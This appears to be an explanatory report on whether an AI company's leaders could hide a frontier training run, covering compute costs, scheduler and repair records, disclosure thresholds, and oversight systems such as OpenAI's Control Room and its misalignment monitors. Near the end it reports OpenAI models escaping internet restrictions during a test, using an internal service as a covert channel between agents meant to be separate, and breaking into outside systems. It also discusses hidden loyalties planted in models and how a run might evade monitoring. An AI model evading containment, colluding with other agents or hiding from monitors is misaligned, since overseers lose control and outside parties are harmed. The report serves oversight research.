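# Whether an AI company's leaders could hide a frontier training run from their own organization

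## What a secret training project is and whom it would be hidden from

A frontier training run is the computation that produces, or substantially improves, an AI model at or near the best capability of its day. It uses a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. Many people in the company ordinarily know about it, because engineers assign the chips, researchers watch the model improve, finance staff pay the bills and directors approve the budget. A secret training project is a run whose existence or purpose the company's leaders hide from its board, most of its staff and its auditors. Researchers who write about the possibility treat it as a risk to prepare for and cite no actual case.

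Leaders who want to hide a training run's existence must keep people from noticing that the chips are busy. If they hide only its purpose, they can let colleagues see the run and give them a cover story, which is a false or incomplete explanation of what they see. Companies routinely keep unreleased models from customers and rivals, but the people who oversee management know about them. A secret training project differs from this ordinary commercial secrecy because leaders hide its existence or purpose from those overseers too.

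### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of what researchers know about advanced AI and its risks, describes development as a series of overlapping stages. In the first, developers and data workers collect text, images and other material, filter out duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and gradually learns the patterns in them. This produces a general-purpose "base model" and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Research staff design the run, and infrastructure engineers keep the machines and the network between them working. Some developers own the chips, while others rent them, which involves an outside company from the start.

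Post-training turns the base model into something useful. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, people or software score the attempts, and the training process updates the model toward better scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that post-training needs a moderate amount of computation and a lot of labour, though developers are reducing the labour by using synthetic data, which models generate. Evaluation staff test the model's skill and safety between rounds of training, and the developers repeat the cycle until the results satisfy them.

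A company can deploy a model externally, to customers, or internally, for its own use. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, insiders can often use models, or get information about them, well before they are announced. Outsiders know little about systems that a company uses only internally.

A secret project could leave out much of this, since it needs no product team, customers or launch. It could also start from a base model and a dataset that the company had produced openly, so the pre-training and data teams would not have to be involved. That shortcut has become more valuable because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Leaders would still need a large block of chips, someone to run the training and someone to find out whether it worked.

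### Why anyone worries about secrecy inside a company

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest statement of the worry. Its argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse. AI systems that can do the work of those soldiers and officials, and that outperform human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, would remove that check. The leaders of the organisations that build these systems are among the people best placed to exploit the change.

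Company leaders could do this in two ways. One is exclusive access, where a few executives can use a much stronger model than anyone else can. The other is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in a model to serve a particular person or group. An executive might have each generation of internal AI systems build the loyalty into the next, until governments and armies unknowingly buy systems that have it.

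Forethought notes that senior figures have a large say in who gets the company's chips and could steer more of them to their own projects. They could also demand unmonitored use of the best models, citing productivity or legal liability, and understate what those models can do. In April 2025, no rule required a company to disclose the capabilities of a model it used only internally.

All this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Davidson and his co-authors concede that it would have been very difficult at that time to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. Davidson gave some reasons in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The company keeps records of its training data, and the plotters may not be able to delete them all. Employees may run tests nobody anticipated. Someone may examine the stored model five years later with a method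 that did not exist when the plotters trained it. For most of the period of rapid AI-driven progress, he thought, a would-be plotter who analyzed the plan might conclude "seems like you might get caught", although he expected superintelligent systems to find a workable plan eventually. That uncertainty offers some protection, since it would deter many people who would seize power if it were easy.

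Leaders might not need a secret frontier run to seize power. In the same interview, Davidson imagined post-training staff adding one unreported stage at the end of an otherwise open process, which could take far less computation. Executives could also train a model openly and then restrict who may use it. They would use a secret frontier run if they wanted a model stronger than any their colleagues know about. Records of chips and money are therefore directly relevant to detecting such a run, but much less relevant to detecting a small hidden change to a known model.

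Among other remedies, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies share information from those records about who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. For high-stakes uses such as AI research, they say trusted outsiders should get the information and the public should get a redacted version. Where full publication is unsafe, the recipients should still include a significant number of employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Independent auditors would need enough access to confirm that the information is accurate. The proposal also includes whistleblower protections as a backstop.

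Anthropic has announced a partial step in this direction. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal that, by January 1, 2027, the company will keep centralised records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. Anthropic set this target in 2026, which suggests that even a leading company did not yet have such a complete record. The public version does not specify who would receive an alert about the chief executive.

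That gap matters because senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how insiders and others might tamper with models. But the study also notes that executives' actions are more visible within the organisation than those of the junior engineers who handle training data and models every day.

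### The people who would have to be kept out

A trace is a record or observable effect of a secret project that someone who doesn't know about the project could come across. A large training run leaves traces in several departments, and each group of observers normally sees a different part of them.

| Observer | What they normally see | What they normally lack |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Budgets, large contracts, management's account of research plans | Raw technical records, and staff of their own to interpret them |
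| Finance staff | Invoices, purchase orders, payroll, spending by department | Knowledge of what a given computation was for |
| Infrastructure engineers | The scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips and logs them) and telemetry (routine readings such as power draw and temperature) | The business reason for a job, and often the content of the model |
| Researchers | Their own experiments, shared code, the queue for chips, models available to staff | Work behind other teams' permissions, and company-wide spending |
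| Outside auditors | The accounts, contracts, selected transactions, management's explanations | A technical view of the computing |
| Suppliers | Chip orders, rented capacity, electricity use | What the company's leaders told its board |

Only the people at the top can routinely put these pieces together. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, described a deliberate separation of information there. Gizmodo reported from his recollections that the company divided information among separate Slack workspaces with layered permissions. Figures for revenue and the rate of spending were "closely guarded", according to the summary in Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*. A researcher there who noticed an unusually busy cluster would have had trouble checking the suspicion against financial figures. This is one person's memory of one company,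 but the practices he describes are ordinary and need no sinister motive.

Security staff are hard to place in the table. They hold the records of who opened which system, so leaders would have to tell some of them about the project or keep it out of their view. Reviewers of training data are in a similar position. For a time, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its post-training data against its published statement of how its models should behave. It stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Such sampling can expose tampering with a known model, but it would catch a separate project only if that project's data passed through the same system.

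### Existence, sight and understanding

Suppose a block of chips runs for three months under a dull project name. Whether this exposes anything depends on the answers to three questions, and people who argue about secrecy often go wrong by answering one and assuming the answers to the other two.

- Does a trace exist? The scheduler may have logged the job, or the leaders may have arranged for it to run where no such log is kept.
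- Does anyone outside the secret see it? A log that only two trusted engineers can open is a trace with no audience.
- Does that person grasp its meaning and act? An engineer may take the job for routine work. Another may suspect the truth and stay silent, from doubt or fear or because there is nobody safe to tell.

For the project to stay secret, the answer to at least one of the three questions must be no for each person, and this must hold for as long as the records survive.

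### Two starting positions

The first view is that a project this large cannot stay hidden from so many people. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 employees in roughly the year French-Owen spent there, according to Willison's (2025) commentary on French-Owen's account. Windows Central reported that news outlets regularly published leaked information before the company announced it to its own staff. Leaders would also have to hide the project from suppliers and auditors, who have their own records and duties. A chief executive cannot, for example, edit a supplier's copy of an invoice.

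The opposing view is that compartments and ordinary accounting make concealment easy. A compartment is a group allowed to know about a project while colleagues are not. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that when a company builds AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, only a few teams in an internal silo, plus leadership and security staff, will know what the latest systems can do. Its author expects leaders to prolong the secrecy because they fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and being shut down. A company that already spends heavily on computing can also put more computing under an existing budget line without it looking unusual.

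Both arguments have a weakness. The AI Futures Project mainly predicts secrecy from the public and most employees, while company leaders and probably the White House would know. It doesn't argue that directors or accountants would be fooled. It also says its prediction would be wrong if the training method were hard to conceal by nature, such as learning continuously from millions of customer conversations. The first view relies on headcount, which can mislead. If a company triples in a year, at least two thirds of its staff are newcomers with little sense of what normal activity looks like.

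Much of the disagreement is about whether observers judge independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trace certainly exists and each of a hundred people has a 20 per cent chance of seeing it. Anyone who sees it has a 10 per cent chance of understanding and reporting it. Each person then has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, and if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one person does is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent. Now suppose all hundred would first ask the same vice-president what the job was for, and the answer has a 70 per cent chance of satisfying every one of them. The probability of exposure drops to about 26 per cent. Permissions also make the chances dependent, because one decision can prevent a whole department from seeing the trace.

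Siloing is also a safeguard. In the AXRP interview, Davidson recommended it so that the people training a model cannot see the tests it will face and teach it to pass them. But it also keeps colleagues from noticing a project they ought to question. Davidson and his interviewer agreed that neither knew much about how the leading companies are organised internally, which suggests that much of this debate rests on guesswork.

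Automation will change how hard it is to hide a secret project from some observers, but not all. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. A secret project would then need fewer people, and there might be fewer researchers outside it to grow suspicious. AI systems could themselves become observers if companies configure them to alert independent parties to a plot, as Forethought proposes. The electricity supplier would still bill the company for the power the project used.

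## How large a secret run would be beside the company's normal computing

How easily colleagues would notice a secret run depends partly on its share of the company's computing. The runs a plotter might want differ in size by a factor of ten thousand, from a small adjustment of an existing model to a new model trained from scratch. Two formulas convert the size of any run into the number of chips it needs and its cost in dollars.

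### From model size to chips and dollars

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. For a language model,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that tracks AI computing, explains the six as the sum of about two operations per parameter to pass one token through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If developers go through the same data several times, they multiply by the number of passes. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. A model with a trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs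 about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Companies allocate and pay for computing in chip-hours, meaning one AI chip in use for one hour:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (effective FLOP per second per chip × 3,600)

Chips run well below their advertised speed in training because they spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Nvidia's H100, which analysts commonly use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second in the number format usual for training. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, an H100 does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours.

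The table uses a rental price of $2.74 per H100 per hour, which is where an index of actual transactions stood in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate at the time was $3.53. An index from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, was at $2.82 in March. The table's power figures follow Epoch AI's method, which nearly doubles each chip's 700 watts to cover the rest of the server and the cooling.

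| | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (fine-tuning job) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 69,000 | 69 million | 690 million |
| Cost at $2.74 per chip-hour | $190,000 | $190 million | $1.9 billion |
| H100s needed to finish in 100 days | 29 | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| Power while running | 40 kilowatts | 40 megawatts | 400 megawatts |
| Cost as a share of OpenAI's 2025 research and development cost | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |
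| Chips as a share of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 0.002% | 1.7% | 17% |

For ordinary pre-training, these costs are probably right to within a factor of two. The 10<sup>26</sup> run would cost about $260 million at 30 per cent utilization and $150 million at 50 per cent. A company with long contracts may also pay less than the market rate. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year commitments (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Newer chips rent for more but also do more work per hour. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

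Reinforcement learning is a bigger exception because the model spends much of the run producing attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently. A project that looks modest in FLOP can therefore still occupy a great many chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilization of only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. At 10 per cent, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 280 million chip-hours and cost roughly $760 million.

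### A share of the money and a share of the chips

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to financial documents described by TechSpot. The fine-tuning job would be a negligible share of that, the 10<sup>26</sup> run about 1%, and the 10<sup>27</sup> run about 10%.

The larger run would affect colleagues who share the chips more than the budget suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That year, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference (running finished models) and research and development. If half of the year-end chips were used for research, a 10<sup>27</sup> run would take a third of that half for more than three months. The 10<sup>26</sup> run would take about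 3 per cent of it.

The same run would take up a larger share of a smaller company's computing. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s, so a run using 290,000 would take about a quarter of all the computing it used for customers and research. At SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, the share would be nearly half.

The relevant column of the table depends on what the leaders want. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as the largest known training run, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on that trend the largest runs would have reached about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by mid-2026, which is beyond the right-hand column. Leaders would probably need a run of about that size to train a model from scratch that was better than any their colleagues knew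 about. They might need far less if they started from the company's own base model, and a hidden change to a known model could fit in the left-hand column.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and a 10<sup>27</sup> run would be under 4 per cent of that. Epoch AI finds that training costs at the frontier rise about 3.5-fold a year, and its *Data Insights* page shows compute spending growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Although a run of fixed size therefore quickly becomes a smaller share of the budget and easier to hide, a run that keeps up with the frontier takes about the same share each year.

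### The pool of experiments

A hidden run would be harder to spot because laboratories spend a significant share of their research computing on work other than the few models everyone could name. Denain and Wu took total spending on research compute from the stock-market documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They then compared these totals with their estimates of what the final training run behind each released model cost.

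| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are very uncertain. One family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's figure, and without it the share falls to about 12 per cent. Still, all three companies used most of their research compute for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research, and models they never released, rather than for final runs.

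Companies spend so much on experiments because a long pre-training run is expensive to repeat, so researchers test their methods on smaller runs first. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, called such experiments essential before committing to the large run. Epoch AI leaves these "derisking runs" out of its count of final training, even though they prepare for it.

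Analysts estimate a company's spending on experiments by subtracting the cost of its released models from its total computing bill. A model that leaders trained and never announced would be counted with the failed experiments, so the estimate would not reveal it. For OpenAI, that experimental spending was about $4.5 billion in 2024, and a 10<sup>26</sup> run at the October 2026 price would be about 4 per cent of it.

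A colleague or director who saw only the total would also struggle to say what it should be, because experiments vary in size, many fail, and a research team can seldom predict how many it will need. The size of the released model wouldn't settle the question either, since a company can have innocent reasons for spending more on research compute while using less for its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

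More recent figures show a similar balance between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Any baseline also goes out of date quickly because spending is growing so fast. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Rijo reports that $5 billion of the company's compute that quarter came under short-term commitments. That short-term portion alone was 26 times the price of the 10<sup>26</sup> run.

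A secret run's spending would be easier to hide in the experimental pool than its use of chips. An annual total for "experiments" can cover one very large job or ten thousand small ones, but researchers waiting for capacity can tell the difference. Denain and Wu add that experimental work leaves chips idle between jobs and during debugging, whereas a final run keeps them busy. A block of 290,000 chips working steadily for 100 days would be unlike most of the company's other computing. It is harder to say whether a block of 29,000 would stand out, since a company preparing a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or more might well do test runs at that scale.

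### How complete the records would have to be

Under one proposal, an inspector asks the company to explain where all its chip-hours went and checks whether enough are missing to have trained a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspector verifies entries, for instance by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart had treaties between states in mind, though they say many of their methods would also suit domestic rules.

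In the worked example, a fleet of 1.74 million H100s supplies about 15 billion chip-hours in a year. The register would have to account for more than 95 per cent of those hours to rule out a secret run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and more than 99.5 per cent to rule out one of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. No realistic register could exclude the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP job, which would use only one chip-hour in 220,000.

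The company's explanation of its chip-hours has to be more specific than a label. Suppose half of that fleet did research and nine-tenths of the research went on experiments, as OpenAI's 2024 figures would suggest. The label "experiments" would then cover nearly 7 billion chip-hours, enough for about ten runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that, with most methods of classifying what chips are doing, it is hard to show that too few unverified hours remain for a secret run.

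### Legal thresholds

Governments have used training compute to decide which developers must report to them, partly because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and about their cybersecurity and risk management practices. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the rule lasted from October 2023 until January 2025, when the new administration rescinded the order.

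California later used the same number for a different purpose in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including later fine-tuning. The largest of these developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. This requirement is more relevant to a secret project than a rule about products would be, but it doesn't require companies to report each training run.

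The European Union has a lower threshold. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of learning that it will. At the price used here, such a run costs about $19 million, or 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 research and development cost. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report a model it never sold.

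These thresholds once covered only exceptional projects but now cover fairly ordinary ones. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. All the rules also depend on the developer's own declaration. Leaders running a secret project would not make one, but they would then need a lawyer or compliance officer who either didn't know about the project or kept quiet about it.

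Outsiders could rarely contradict the company's leaders from public information. When a company publishes little about how it trained a model, Epoch AI usually marks its compute estimate "speculative", which means the 90 per cent interval runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times it. The GPT-4 estimate is in that category. A speculative estimate of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is consistent with a run well below the European threshold, and with one three times the size of the 10<sup>27</sup> example.

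The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has proposed an international agreement with much lower limits (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). It would prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require developers to declare any above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A run of that smaller size costs about $19,000, so the agreement would cover the small fine-tuning run and many of the experiments that laboratories routinely run.

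## Compute allocation and cluster scheduling records

The legal thresholds work only if a company declares its runs. Inside the company, software records much of a run automatically, because nobody can operate thousands of chips without knowing which job is on which machine. The people who request the chips and the people who repair them also create records.

The table follows a hypothetical run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 29,000 H100s for 100 days, from the first request to the release of the chips. It describes common practice, but companies differ, especially in how long they keep records.

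| Step | Record | Who can normally read it | How long it usually lasts | Who could restrict or alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota request and approval | Application, reply, revised compute budget | Team leads, research managers, compute planners | As long as email and planning files, often years | Executives who control the budget |
| Scheduler queue | Owner, project name, number of chips, time of submission | Sometimes every user of the cluster, sometimes only its engineers | Months to years, as administrators choose | Cluster administrators |
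| Placement on chips | List of machines, start time | Infrastructure engineers | Same as the queue entry | Cluster administrators |
| Training | Learning curves, settings, notes | The project's own team | Often as long as the model is of interest | The project's leader |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) | Large files, storage use by project | The team sees the contents, storage engineers the size | Mostly days or weeks, with a few kept for years | The team and storage administrators |
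| Failures and restarts | Alerts, repair tickets, incident reports | Engineers on call, data-centre technicians | Often years for tickets, less for raw alerts | Managers of several separate systems |
| Release of the chips | End time, total chip-hours | Compute planners, teams waiting for capacity | Totals can outlast the entries behind them | Cluster administrators |

### Requests and queues

Teams compete for chips well before anyone submits a job. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reassessed its teams' computing budgets every quarter, and that researchers who needed more between reviews could apply for "flex" capacity. A chief executive could skip the application, but the planners who allocate computing power among teams would still need an entry for the 29,000 chips, because their totals have to match the number of machines the company owns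 or rents. That entry might contain only a project name.

Engineers then submit the job to the scheduler. Slurm, an open-source scheduler used by many universities and research centres, has unusually detailed public documentation. According to an older Debian manual page, Slurm's job database shows all information to all users unless administrators restrict it. Many administrators do so for good reasons. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)*, for instance, advises limiting what users can see of each other's jobs. Restricted job records are therefore weak evidence that leaders are hiding a training run.

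OpenAI runs its research jobs on a different system, Kubernetes, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes access rules that give each person only the permissions their role requires. These rules protect the company against spies and careless employees, but they may also prevent a researcher on another team from listing the jobs on a cluster. The engineers who run the cluster can still list them.

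Leading AI companies have mostly not made public how long they keep such records, but Slurm users give some idea of how long other organizations do. In *Manually initiating a DB purge*, Young (2024) told other administrators that his site had three years of job records, had no need to track anything and wanted to keep only twelve months. Slurm does not archive old jobs when it purges them unless an administrator has configured it to, according to the manual from SchedMD, Slurm's developer. An investigator who arrives two years after a run might find that a routine purge has deleted its record, even if nobody meant to hide it.

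Other parts of the record can survive longer. Some sites also store the script that launched each job, which reveals much more than the job's name and size. These scripts accumulated without limit until a May 2026 release let operators purge them (Nielsen, 2026, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*). Slurm also totals usage by hour, day and month, and operators can set a separate expiry date for these totals. An auditor who finds 69 million chip-hours in the totals and no jobs to account for them would have good reason to ask questions, even though the totals could not show what the chips had done.

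### Keeping a long run going

Large training runs are synchronous. Each chip works on its share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before any can continue, so one broken chip can stop thousands. The best-known count of such stoppages is in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model, whose main run had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78 per cent to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene substantially by hand only three times.

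That works out at one interruption for every 51,000 chip-hours. If the same rate held for the runs in the previous section, they would look like this:

| | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 69,000 | 69 million | 690 million |
| Unexpected interruptions | 1 or 2 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Average time between them in a 100-day run | Weeks | 1 hour 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
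| Substantial interventions by hand | Probably none | 10 | 100 |

These figures are rough, because newer chips may fail more or less often and better software can keep a run going when a machine fails. After a failure, staff or software must find the bad machine, replace it with a spare and reload the last checkpoint. In the largest run, a team that saved a checkpoint every hour would usually hit another failure before the next one, so it would have to save far more often or build software that tolerates failures.

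Checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. In a common set-up, one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes about 14 terabytes, because it includes both the model and the intermediate values needed to resume training. Storage engineers would see the space fill and empty without being able to open the files. The people who manage the electricity might also see signs of the run. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that checkpoint writes and other pauses can cut a site's power draw from nearly full to 20 or 25 per cent within seconds. Such signals show that a very large job is running, though they may not reveal what type of job it is.

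Repairs involve people who have no other connection with the project. At Meta's rate, a 10<sup>26</sup> run would have about 1,100 hardware interruptions. Some need only a restart, while others require a repair ticket and a technician's visit to a particular rack. Repair tickets are usually kept in a different system from the scheduler's log, under different managers. The technician doesn't need to know what the job was for and probably wouldn't ask. But if the planners listed that hall as idle or not yet open, a steady flow of tickets for worn-out chips would be evidence that it was in use.

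The training team itself needs a written record of its experiments. Meta gave the team that trained its OPT-175B model 1,024 chips and three months. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describe how the team restarted the final run several times with different settings and logged the reason for each experiment. Companies now use specialised software for part of this record. Neptune, which makes one such tool, advertises live monitoring of experiments that last several weeks and detailed logs of a model's settings and internal state. *OpenAI to Enhance Research Capabilities With Neptune Acquisition* (Bowden, 2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune in late 2025. These logs would be the clearest evidence of a secret run's purpose because they show a model improving, but they are also the easiest to keep from colleagues, since hardly anyone outside the team needs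 them.

A problem in one job can affect people working on something unrelated. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes how engineers disrupted ChatGPT's search feature in July 2025 by making a faulty change to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also ran some customer services. On another occasion, a new service for collecting measurements overloaded the management software of most of OpenAI's large clusters, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. In a third incident, according to OpenAI, the software that assigns computing capacity to models processed a backlog of outdated reassignments all at once, which took several systems out of service for about half an hour.

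In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around their internet restrictions during a cybersecurity test and used an internal service for software packages as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The models had also broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The outside security firm CrowdStrike helped investigate, and two research groups wrote their own reports. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI's leaders were hiding this model from the board. But a job that breaks a shared service draws attention from people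 outside the project, and a secret project on shared machines would run that risk for months.

### The people who lose chips

Researchers nearly always want more chips than they have, so a large new job takes capacity from someone, who then has a reason to ask where it went. The best-documented dispute over computing capacity concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years.

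The company disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised share, and that leadership had routinely refused its requests for flex capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OODA Loop carried a similar account from a member of the team. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

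Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but the accounts agree on the main point. Five people said the trouble got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

So staff can notice a missing allocation, and some of them will eventually talk about it. But the case suggests limits on what they can find out. The team knew how much compute it had received, but one source said nobody had told it how to calculate the 20 per cent. That could have meant an equal share each year, or a small share at first and most of it in the fourth year. The team also could not tell from its own allocation what the chips it was refused were being used for. Nothing suggests that the company was hiding a project, but the team would have seen much the same evidence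 if it had been.

The dispute also took ten months to reach the press, long enough for a company to finish three 100-day training runs. Superalignment had the unusual advantage of being able to compare its allocation with a public promise. Most teams can compare theirs only with last quarter's budget and their impression that other teams are getting more.

A larger run would be much harder to hide. At OpenAI, a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run would take about a third of the research chips and affect nearly every team. If planners spread the loss from a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run evenly, each team would lose only 3% of its chips. Teams used to having requests turned down would probably blame the usual shortage.

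### Central oversight at OpenAI

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI built a more complete picture of the jobs on its research machines. It did this to control its models, but some of the same records would help expose a secret training run.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that connects every research workload that draws output from a model, including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system halts its output within 35 seconds. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks the job's permission when the job next requests output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that this software refuses requests by default if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. The refusal covers all research jobs on frontier models,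 and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, makes this control part of a wider plan covering a model's whole life. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt does not require researchers to build a stop function into their own programs. A research team therefore couldn't avoid it just by writing its program differently. To run frontier reinforcement learning outside it, a team would need an exemption or a separate system for running models, and engineers would have to set up either one.

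Control Room, as OpenAI describes it, would list a secret reinforcement learning run on the company's research infrastructure. It might show little of a pre-training run, because a model in pre-training need not produce any output except in occasional tests.

OpenAI also monitors what its models do during training. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, starting with detectors that read a model's internal activity, followed by automated investigators and then people. Coverage had earlier been incomplete. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. 日本時事新聞 reported that by November OpenAI was monitoring all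 inference by frontier models in its research systems. Under the August procedure, a top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams together, which are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

Three teams could potentially notice a secret run under this system. But the monitors look for misconduct by the model, such as stealing data or getting past safeguards, so an unauthorised run started by executives might not trigger an alert if the model behaved well. The amount of computing used for monitoring could be more revealing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers, so a large reinforcement learning run would noticeably increase that amount. If the run were exempt from monitoring, an auditor could look for chips running inference without the corresponding monitoring.

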